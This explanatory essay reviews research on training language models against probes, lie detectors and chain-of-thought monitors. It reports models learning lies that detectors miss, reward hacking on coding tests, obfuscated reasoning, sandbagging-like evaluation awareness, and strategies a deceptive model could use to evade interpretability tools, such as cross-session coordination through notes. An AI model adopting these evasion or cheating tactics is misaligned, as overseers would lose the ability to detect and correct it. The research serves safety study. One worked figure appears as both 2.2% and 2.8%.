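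A frozen copy avoids some of these problems because training can't alter how it reads a given text, though training can still alter the text itself. In longer runs, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy rated as harmless. The copy also lacks what the trained model learns later, so if the coding agent lies about something it learned during training, the copy may not recognise the lie.

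### Why two papers can both report that monitoring survived

The original probe did badly under the method of Libon and colleagues, although they describe the method in their title as training "without losing monitorability". Both findings can be correct because they concern different probes. Libon and colleagues fitted a new linear probe to each trained model and found that it separated harmful from harmless answers about as well as a probe on the starting model. Fel and colleagues tested both new probes and the original. After training with a gradient, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, but the original failed. In terms of the five levels of monitoring, the concept stayed readable at the second level but not reliably at the first.

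A successful refit doesn't mean that the training worked, either. Libon and colleagues could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 in models they had trained against a frozen linear probe, but those models still gave harmful answers. The new probe also may not work on every kind of data. Their new honesty probes were nearly perfect on the kind of data used to fit them but had an AUROC of only about 0.7 on MASK. That was only slightly below the 0.73 measured before training, but a company might not want to rely on such a probe in the first place.

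### Using the probe only to label preferences

Developers can make the probe's influence on the weights less direct by using it only to decide which of two answers is better. Wehner and Fritz tried this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They had a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from the internet. For each comment, they labelled the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected.

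They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability the current model gives an answer and π₀ the probability the starting model gave it, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The probe is used only to label the pairs, so neither it nor the activations appear in the loss.

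| Source of the labels | Toxic replies | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of refitted probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. After training, the probes that had supplied the labels still had an AUROC of 0.977 when one probe was used and 0.987 when ten were. Surprisingly, probes did worst after the training that had not used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer answers with low probe scores encourages it to keep the features that the probe reads.

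That explanation needs more evidence. Fel and colleagues also ran DPO with labels from a text judge, and their original harmfulness probe stayed at 0.86 to 0.87. They had every trained model process the same 1,000 written answers. Wehner and Fritz applied their probes to activations recorded while each model wrote its own replies, so differences between the replies may account for some of the differences in AUROC. Wehner and Fritz used a single seed, and the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies out of 100. Their experiment does show that labelling with a probe can leave the probe usable.

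The same researchers put a frozen probe into the loss while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments, so that it could learn from the comments without becoming as toxic as they were. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the probe penalty raised it to 35%. The probes in the loss scored between 0.942 and 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Refitted probes scored 0.957 to 0.973. Both the damage to the probes and the benefit were small, and a stronger penalty might have increased both.

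### When training finds lies that the detector misses

Preference labels can still teach a model to evade a detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a situation in which lying is rewarded unless someone notices. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts the context. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. A company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the false answer is that everything has worked normally.

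Most of the simulated labellers are cheap and prefer the lie. If a lie detector raises an alarm, a more expensive labeller checks the answer. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a labeller prefers the truthful answer is

e^(value of truth) / (e^(value of truth) + e^(value of lie))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, although the paper reports 5%.

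The detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the data. Cundy and Gleave trained the same model on the resulting labels, using either DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Here, the scores came from a reward model trained on the same labels.

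With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the share of lies the detector caught during labelling. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The jump came at a detection rate of about 70–75%. DPO produced no such jump. The DPO model lied in 15% of its answers when the detector caught 82% of lies, and the lie rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

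A weak detector doesn't explain the 93% by itself. If the detector catches 57% of lies and the model lies without regard to it, the average value of a lie is

0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying would be a bad strategy. Lying earns more only if the model writes the kinds of lie that the detector misses, and the model trained with GRPO learned to write them. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and gets feedback on which wording works. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model can't easily learn what makes a lie go unnoticed. It mostly learns how often labellers prefer lies in general. At a detection rate of 82%, they prefer the lie in roughly one pair out of five, which is close to the 15% of answers in which the model lied.

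This evasion happened in the text. The detector always read the original model's activations, so changes to the trained model's activations could not have hidden anything from it. Using a frozen copy therefore doesn't guarantee honest answers, even though it worked well for harmfulness in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

Many of the lies from the model that lied in 93% of its answers scored just below the alarm threshold but still well above truthful answers. A monitor with a lower threshold could have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Training had lowered the scores about as far as the labels rewarded, which is a good reason to monitor with a lower threshold than the one used in training.

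### Detector quality and distance from the starting model

A company can often catch more lies by accepting more false alarms, without building a better detector. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a threshold that wrongly flagged one truthful answer in 1,000 caught about 68% of the lies, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100 caught about 91%. For 60,000 truthful answers, the second threshold would lead to 600 unnecessary checks instead of 60. The extra 540 checks are probably worthwhile, because GRPO starts to produce models that lie when the detection rate falls below a point between those two rates.

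Keeping the model close to an honest starting point can also prevent evasion. GRPO maximises

J = R − β × KL

where R is the reward and the KL divergence now measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. With the detector that caught about 68% of lies, values of β below 0.05 gave models in which around 90% of answers were undetected lies. Larger values brought the rate of lying towards zero. At a very low β of 0.001, the answers all followed one template, which began by announcing caution and then gave vague "initial reports" of an approximate figure. With the detector that caught 91%, β mattered much less.

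A high β protects honesty only if the starting model is honest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already had honesty training, but penalizing drift from a dishonest model would help preserve its dishonesty. The penalty also limits changes the developers want. Cundy and Gleave note that modern training of reasoning models uses lower and lower values of β, so developers may not have this protection where it matters most.

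Lie detectors tend to become more accurate as models grow, so developers could catch more lies at the same false alarm rate. But a more capable reward model may learn from fewer examples that certain lies go unpunished. When Cundy and Gleave used a stronger reward model with GRPO, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. They found no clear trend across models of one, three and eight billion parameters, and tested only one dataset.

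The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models trained with reinforcement learning could evade standard linear probes but not probes that use attention or take the highest score over all tokens. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, used deception probes in reinforcement learning. Libon and colleagues cite its results and Cundy and Gleave's as evidence that training can produce either evasion or better behaviour, depending on the detector, the algorithm and how strongly training restrains drift.

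### Methods that do not reward a low reading

In all these experiments, training rewards a low score, directly or through labels. Developers can also use the direction found by a probe or a difference of means without training the model to reduce anything along it.

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. This can remove the pressure on the weights to change. Suppose the training data favour a sycophancy level of 1 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 1. If steering already supplies the 1, the weights can stay as they are, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. But if the steering is too strong and supplies 3, training may change the weights to subtract 2, and the model could end up contradicting its users without reason once the steering stops.

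Fel and colleagues tested this on the preference training that had made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Most of the preferred answers in that data came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and most of the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so the model in training can pick up the trait from the contrast between their answers. But an AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the answers, and more often in the rejected ones.

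Removing 30,000 pairs that activated the sycophancy probe therefore reduced the problem only slightly. Adjusting the reward by each answer's sycophancy score did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only because the model learns less of everything. A method that scores individual answers can't do much when hardly any answer shows the trait. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to show it unasked, also did no better than lowering the learning rate.

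Preventative steering did better than these methods, keeping much of the benefit of preference training with less of the added sycophancy. The penalty on reliance described in the last section did best, and also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The comparison measured sycophancy and ability, so it doesn't show whether a sycophancy probe would still work after preventative steering.

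Concept ablation during fine-tuning instead deletes the unwanted direction from the activations, so the model has to learn the task without it. Fel and colleagues tried several forms of this on image models. One task was to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Every training image of a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, and no other training image did. A classifier trained normally on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% on X-rays where collapsed lungs and drains didn't always appear together. Training on balanced data gave 56.0%, and both ablation and penalties on reliance on the drain closed most of the gap. The test had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

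In that experiment the researchers froze the layers before the deletion, so those layers could not learn to encode the drain differently. If they are free to change, training may rebuild the concept, as it did in the linear model of the last section. Ablation is therefore a safer choice when developers train only the layers after the deletion. At the ninth layer of DINOv2, erasure brought the original Waterbirds probe close to chance, whereas penalties on reliance left its AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0, with worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%.

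### The level these results reach

The experiments test particular probes at particular layers, so they bear on level 3 of Hubinger's tree, best-case robustness to training. A frozen probe clearly fails when the model is trained by backpropagating through it. A harmfulness score used as a reward came close to passing on two small models, because an independent grader confirmed that harm had fallen and the original probe still worked. An updated probe can pass only if we count the refitting, and the labelled examples it requires, as part of the tool.

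This is partial evidence for level 3, from a few concepts and mostly short runs. It doesn't bear on level 6, because none of the experiments tested a tool that covers a whole model.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update the probe instead of freezing it | Reduces harm where a frozen probe mostly fails, and can increase honesty | Needs labelled examples throughout, can disrupt text, and the original probe still fails | Fairly good: three models, and Fel and colleagues also found reduced harm |
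| Use the score as a reward, without a gradient through it | The original probe keeps most of its accuracy | More refusals of safe prompts for harmfulness | Moderate: two models with one run each, plus three repetitions of Countdown |
| Read the score in a frozen copy | Training can't change how the copy reads a text | Training can still find text that the copy misjudges | Moderate: good results for harmfulness, but evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiment |
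| Label pairs with the probe and train with DPO | Little evasion and little damage to the probe | Some lying or toxicity remains | Moderate: two small studies of different concepts |
| Set the threshold to catch over 90% of lies | GRPO gives mostly honest models | More false alarms to check | Limited: one dataset |
| Penalise drift from an honest starting model | Prevents evasion even with a weaker detector | Slows other learning, and needs an honest model to start from | Limited: one dataset |
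| Preventative steering | Less sycophancy without rewarding a low reading | The strength needs tuning | Thin: one comparison |
| Concept ablation during fine-tuning | Removes a shortcut that the training data can't rule out | Training may rebuild the concept if earlier layers can change | Moderate for image models |

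## When the model itself tries not to be read

Gradient descent produced all the evasion in the experiments so far. It changed activations or favoured certain wordings because this lowered a loss or raised a reward, and there is no sign that any of the models planned to get past a probe. A deceptive model in Hubinger's sense, which is trying to influence its own training, would have a reason to plan this and to hide its aims from any method its developers might use to read them.

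### Gradient descent and a deceptive model as opponents

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger guesses that it would be harder to build transparency tools that withstand a deceptive model than ones that withstand gradient descent. Gradient descent works in small, local steps, and researchers who understood training well enough could see what each step did. A deceptive model might be at least as clever as a person and could work out a strategy in advance.

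A model that can save notes in a database and look them up later could use a very simple strategy. It could commit itself to acting as its developers want until something very strange happens, and to reconsidering everything then. Until that point it has no plot to think about, so a tool that searches its activations for plotting correctly finds none. The model doesn't need to know how its thoughts are encoded or which tool the developers use. Developers might keep descriptions of their own tools out of the training data, but Hubinger thinks it would be very hard to hide from a large language model that interpretability tools exist.

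This strategy partly answers Nanda's remark that he would have no idea how to hide deceptive thoughts from an alien mind-reader, since he could avoid thinking them. Developers have a chance of catching the crudest version because they can read the database, but a commitment that the model kept only as a habit of thought would leave no note there.

Hubinger compares the problem to building a lie detector. He guesses that people could learn to fool any detector built with present-day neuroscience, even one that used an MRI scanner, perhaps just by reasoning about how it worked. Researchers can see far more of a network's neurons than of a person's, which makes detection easier. But a model may also control its thinking better than a person does, for example by choosing what to write in its database. It might even shape its own training, much as people reward themselves with sweets for doing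 their homework.

He also gives two reasons why gradient descent could be harder for a tool to withstand than a scheming model. Gradient descent has more direct access to a model's internals than the model itself has, and training generally uses far more computing power than running the model. The experiments on harmful answers support the first reason, since passing a gradient through a linear probe nearly ruined the probe within 50 updates, which a scheming model would find hard to match. But if developers train a deceptive model on a tool's output, the tool has to withstand both gradient descent and the model at once.

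McGuinness and colleagues reported in December 2025 that models trained to evade monitors can also evade monitors that weren't used in their training. This shows that such evasion is possible, but not that models naturally tend towards it.

### What a clean report is worth if the model may be deceptive

Suppose the company that makes the coding agent has a tool that finds a hidden objective in any model that isn't trying to evade the tool, and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and 20 of those are deceptive and get past the tool. The tool flags the other 80, so 920 models get a clean report, and 20 of those 920, or 2.2%, are deceptive.

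The clean report has reduced the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 2.2%. But it has slightly raised the chance that the model is deceptive, from 2% to 2.2%, because the tool removed only non-deceptive models. If 90 of the 100 hidden objectives had belonged to deceptive models, a clean report would have lowered the chance of a hidden objective only to 9.1%. The company can't tell which case it is in, because the tool doesn't measure how many models evade it.

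This is the difficulty with levels 4 and 5 of Hubinger's tree, whose tools can't show whether they apply to the model being examined. The only solution he sees is to prevent deception from arising by using a tool that is robust to training.

### Checking for something that deception requires

Hubinger calls this precursor checking. Developers look for something that a bad behaviour requires, and they train the model not to have it. A deceptive model behaves well now in order to get something later, so it seems that it must plan beyond its present task. The argument has two lines:

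if a model is deceptive, it plans far ahead
so if it doesn't plan far ahead, it isn't deceptive

If a tool could measure how far ahead a model plans, and stayed accurate when developers trained on it, it would then rule out deception without having to recognise it. The tool would have to cover the whole model, since one long-range planner in an unexamined part would be enough for deception. Developers would also have to start using it before the model became deceptive, because a deceptive model could hide its planning.

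The second line is only as reliable as the first. Hubinger says developers would have to guarantee that the precursor is necessary, and he mentions that long-range planning might not be, because a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself. For example, each session of the coding agent might care only about its own task but expect help from notes that earlier sessions left, and leave notes in turn because it reasons that all the sessions will make the same choice. Together, the sessions could pursue a project for months, even though none of them plans past its own end. A tool that measured any single session's horizon would correctly report that it was short.

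A short planning horizon also doesn't prevent ordinary lies, such as the agent's false report about the answer file, which benefited it within a single task. Many companies also want agents that plan ahead. If an agent has to work on a program for a week, its developers have to let it plan for a week, and that may be long enough to make deception worthwhile. Precursor checking on the planning horizon is therefore much better suited to a model that answers questions than to a long-running agent.

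Some understanding of the training process is a safer candidate, because Hubinger's definition of a deceptive model already includes it, but it is much harder to remove. A model that has read widely about machine learning will know how developers train models like itself, and developers who want help with their research will want it to know this. A model can more easily do without long-range planning in some jobs, but the argument that deception requires such planning is weaker.

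### Keeping training away from deceptive models

Hubinger had defended the same idea in 2019, when a critic on the Alignment Forum argued that transparency tools might not help catch deception. The critic imagined a deceptive model facing an equally clever overseer who can understand the model only through a tool's description of it. The description has to be short enough to read, so the tool must leave things out, and a model that understands the tool can hide its deception in what the tool omits.

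In the critic's example, a network that recognises cars has a separate branch for dim light. The network has learned that its owners will deploy it at night, and it uses darkness as the signal to start misbehaving. The tool omits the branch from its description because the branch looks like a harmless way of coping with bad lighting, so the overseer, who would have understood what it meant, never learns of it. A tool sophisticated enough to include the branch would have to be able to identify why night mattered, and it could then report that the model was deceptive, leaving the overseer nothing to do.

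The critic therefore preferred to train a deception detector directly on models, without a readable description in between. The idea came from a method of training image generators in which one network produces forgeries and another learns to spot them. If the second network saw only a report on shadows and lighting, the forger would need to get only those right. The critic conceded that this plan was impossible if the overseer had to be human.

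Hubinger agreed that there was little hope of catching a fully deceptive model that was trying to fool the tools. He thought it was already too late if developers had to determine whether an arbitrary model was deceptive. Instead, he wanted them to use the tools throughout training, so that they could notice a model beginning to plan further ahead and correct it before it could become deceptive. The tools would then need to work only on the models that training could actually pass through.

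The critic accepted that much of this answered the argument, but thought "already lost" was wrong unless the model was much smarter than the overseer. Another commenter agreed with Hubinger, provided deception develops slowly, and asked what examples anyone would use to train a deception detector. Six years later, Smith and colleagues argued that researchers still lack examples they can be sure of, so Hubinger's position has held up better.

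He had also sketched how the oversight might work. Developers start with a trusted copy of the model and use it, with human help, to inspect later copies. Suppose training needs at least r steps to turn the trusted copy into one that could fool it. The developers inspect the model before r steps have passed. If they find a problem, they check the copy saved halfway back, then the one in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 1,000 saved copies, they need about ten inspections to find where the problem began, provided it persisted once it appeared. They then return to the copy just before that point and train differently.

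This procedure fails if nobody knows r, or if r is very small because a model can become deceptive within a few steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation of its case that its models are safe enough, which is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The procedure also favors models that don't set off the tool's alarm, because each time the developers go back and try again, they keep a change that made the alarm stop, as in retraining until a report is clean. So Hubinger's answer to the critic still depends on a tool that is robust to training.

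### Whether models notice that they are being tested

Researchers can't yet try their tools on models known to deceive for reasons of their own. They can study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which would be very useful to a deceptive model. Researchers can use it to see whether a model's internals reveal something the model leaves unsaid. Evaluation awareness isn't itself deception, since a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would.

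When asked, models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models separated transcripts of the two with an AUROC of about 0.83, against about 0.92 for the best human performance. But models may not mention that they suspect a test unless asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. Asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%, yet the rate of raising the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged only by its unprompted remarks, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

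The rate at which models say they suspect a test has since risen again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had earlier chosen not to report its full results from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 that covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency.

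Anthropic now also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. In Mythos 5.2's audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 43% figure is hard to use, because the model could be much worse outside tests, or just as well behaved and more suspicious.

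Anthropic did measure an effect for some models. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, which made certain kinds of misbehaviour modestly more common, especially going along with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same with a real request. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internals can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

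The internal readings may themselves be unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the internals alone suggested awareness of being evaluated in 6.5% of the model's turns. The model voiced awareness without a matching internal reading in 0.8%, and both showed awareness in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. The internal method therefore clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model voiced it. Those are the easiest cases to check, and if the method misses most of them, it probably also misses many cases where the model says nothing.

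### Whether a tool can read unspoken awareness

Papers on open models at first seem to give a better picture. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple probe, fitted on prompts about whether the model was being tested, generalised well to new data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, and a random-probe control indicated that this wasn't just a general property of the activations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar signal across 35 models, usually strongest slightly before the middle of the network, with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

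The labels are the problem. The second of these papers compared prompts from test sets with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A probe could separate many of these prompts by detecting multiple-choice answers or other features common in written tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines this objection. The labels also record where a prompt came from, not whether the model took it for a test. The model may take a real user's jailbreak attempt for a test, or a test question for an ordinary request.

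Donnelly and colleagues got better labels by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on some 164,000 invented documents describing a company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning. When the prompt identified it as one of the company's models, it added the sign to its answers on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge test and on 14.8% of WildChat prompts. When they added to the prompt that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried this on. The sign therefore depends on what the model has been told about its situation as well as on the form of the question.

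The researchers gave three kinds of tool the model's activations from just before it began to reason, and tested how well each predicted the sign. The first was a linear probe. The second, the Jacobian Lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The third, an Activation Oracle, is a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about an activation that researchers insert into it. These are the AUROCs for the best version of each:

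| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (made to study awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (made to study awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool did well on every set of prompts, and none convincingly beat chance on the last. Even these figures overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, of 22 versions of the lens and of 18 versions of the oracle after seeing the results. The BBH results are weak evidence because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. One probe scored 0.93 on BBH and 0.48 on WildChat, so it had probably learned nothing about awareness that carries over to other prompts.

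Although that probe's direction could not predict whether the model would print the sign, it strongly affected whether the model did. When the researchers added it to the activations at six layers, the share of WildChat answers with the sign rose from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing the other way reduced it to 0.9%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found the reverse in a direction that probes read easily but that had almost no effect on behaviour when researchers injected it at a single layer. A working steering vector is therefore poor evidence that its direction will make a good monitor.

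The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly where the original model would have said that something looked like a test question, and slightly less often where it would have suspected someone's motives. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model voiced such suspicions 14% of the time, but the trained model printed the sign on only 5% of prompts unless told it was being evaluated. The result also comes from one model with one training recipe.

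The tools may have failed partly because the researchers fitted the probes on the original model and then applied them to the trained one. Further training can move a concept to a new direction, as it did in Countdown, so a refitted probe might have done better. But refitting needs labelled examples of unspoken awareness, which the researchers had only because they had taught the model to print a sign. A model hiding its awareness for reasons of its own would not provide such labels.

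## Deciding whether to train a frontier model on interpretability

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have to decide whether to use interpretability tools in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that they never should. He would let developers train on a model's output, but never on the method the model used to reach it or on an interpretability tool's report about that method. Developers need the tool to detect misbehavior, and if they train on its report, the model learns to defeat the tool.

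Mowshowitz's ban also covers indirect pressure, meaning any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or a later one. A company that repairs a training task after an alarm has already broken the rule slightly. Mowshowitz admits that avoiding such pressure is really hard. Taken literally, the ban would stop a company from acting on its own audits, so the practical question is how much pressure a tool can take before it becomes unreliable, and what else the company could use to check the model.

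### The experiment behind the ban

Mowshowitz was responding to an experiment on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, studied models that OpenAI was training on coding tasks by reinforcement learning. The models often cheated. One decompiled files, left in place by accident, that contained the solution. Another wrote a program that searched for the test file when it ran and returned the value the test expected. An automated monitor caught this far more accurately when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions.

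The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. At first this worked, and the agent became more capable without cheating more than an agent trained in the ordinary way. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. In a simpler task where the researchers could easily count the cheating, the penalised agent cheated less than the ordinarily trained one, but still at a fairly high rate. Its cheating didn't set off the monitor, so a company that couldn't count the cheating would have thought the problem was solved.

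Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on frontier models' chains of thought until someone finds a way to do it without this effect. They also worried that fixing only the training tasks where the monitor detects cheating might favour cheating it can't detect, but they had seen no evidence of this.

### The case for finding out

Neel Nanda, who has worked on training with model internals, thinks a general taboo on the practice would be a mistake. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want. Developers already train on behaviour, which can also mislead them, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow that but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easiest to specify using internals, such as that a model should do the right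 thing for the right reason and not because it knows someone is watching. He doesn't know whether using internals in frontier training would do more good than harm, and he wants researchers to find out.

Nanda expects the method to work best when a model could do the task in an acceptable way almost as easily as in the unwanted way. One way to write this is to let g be how hard the good solution is for training to find, b the same for the bad one, and e the extra difficulty of getting the bad one past the tool. Training tends towards the good solution if

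b + e > g

Even a weak tool can be enough if the good solution is only slightly harder to find than the bad one, but if there is no good solution, g is effectively infinite and no tool is strong enough. In Countdown, the number puzzle with the forbidden file, the honest method earned the full reward, and penalising a probe's reading nearly eliminated cheating. Gupta and Jenner, by contrast, rewarded models for producing the harmful text that their probe detected, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of such experiments, suggests that this difference helps explain the conflicting results.

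Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes to make interpretability a normal part of training. Suppose a model trains on text that solves sums in the voice of a pirate. It will get better at sums, but it will also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much of the lesson concerns each feature:

score of feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ(vᵢ·g)

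Here aᵢ is how active the feature is, vᵢ is its direction, and g is now the slope of the loss with respect to the residual stream. At one token, an arithmetic feature might have an activation of 1 and a dot product of −0.4, while a pirate feature has 3 and −0.5, so their scores are −0.4 and −1.5. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training on this token would mostly strengthen the pirate feature. The developers would then keep the part of the update that strengthens the arithmetic feature and reject the rest.

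Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against gradient descent, and its inspirations include preventative steering and concept ablation. The company has a commercial interest in the answer. Developers could also reject only the lessons that the autoencoder represents. But in the essay, Goodfire calls its solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier model.

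### Whether research would lead to careless use

Nanda's critics mostly objected to what companies would do with the research. One commenter feared that Goodfire would sell it to frontier developers. Nanda doubted that Goodfire planned to, since there are only about five possible customers and he didn't expect any of them to pay more than $25 million for something they could rediscover themselves.

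Nanda also thought that changing these companies' heavily optimised training systems would be so much trouble that nobody would do it soon without a large gain. A commenter asked why a company couldn't run the model on its own output once more, apply a probe and add the reading to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", and in another comment the work was estimated at a few days at most. Companies have also long used reward models that are, in effect, linear probes on the last layer of a network. This is most similar to reading a score from a frozen copy of the model, because a reward model is usually a separate network that doesn't change while it is used to compute rewards.

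The critics seem right that adoption would be easy, so Nanda's reassurance on this point is weak. It helps that the easiest version, adding an interpretability reading to the reward without backpropagating through it, has also damaged probes the least in experiments.

Another objection was that developers who train on internals as well as behaviour may have nothing left to check, whereas those who train only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the internals. The commenter expected companies to use any profitable technique until somebody showed that it hid misbehaviour, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that other people could easily run that test, and that "internals" covers many tools. If training ruins linear probes, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work. He added that interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work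 as a final check either, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

This reply is only as strong as the evidence that the tools fail separately. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models had a hidden objective, and a clean report reduced the risk from 10% to 2.8%. Suppose training has made every model pass that tool without removing any of the objectives. A second, equally accurate tool that the training didn't affect would still reduce the risk to 2.8%. But if the training damaged the second tool so that it caught only 15 of the 100, with as many false alarms as before, 85 of the 940 models with clean reports would have a hidden objective. That is a risk of 9%, barely below the original 10%.

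### What developers do about chain of thought

Developers largely agree on how to treat chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called monitoring it a new and fragile opportunity. *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai agreed that developers should be cautious about optimising a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish tests of monitorability and, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

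Companies have found this policy hard to carry out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

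OpenAI made a similar mistake and discovered it after building a system to detect such errors automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the reasoning scored about 1.5% of the outputs in the affected training. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern.

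The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed rare but concerning statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected outputs, and the grader penalized each mention. That would be 15 in every million outputs overall (the review's figure is ten times too high), and the monitorability score might not change. But reinforcement learning runs are so large that the model could still learn to stop mentioning it, and OpenAI would lose evidence that something was wrong. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

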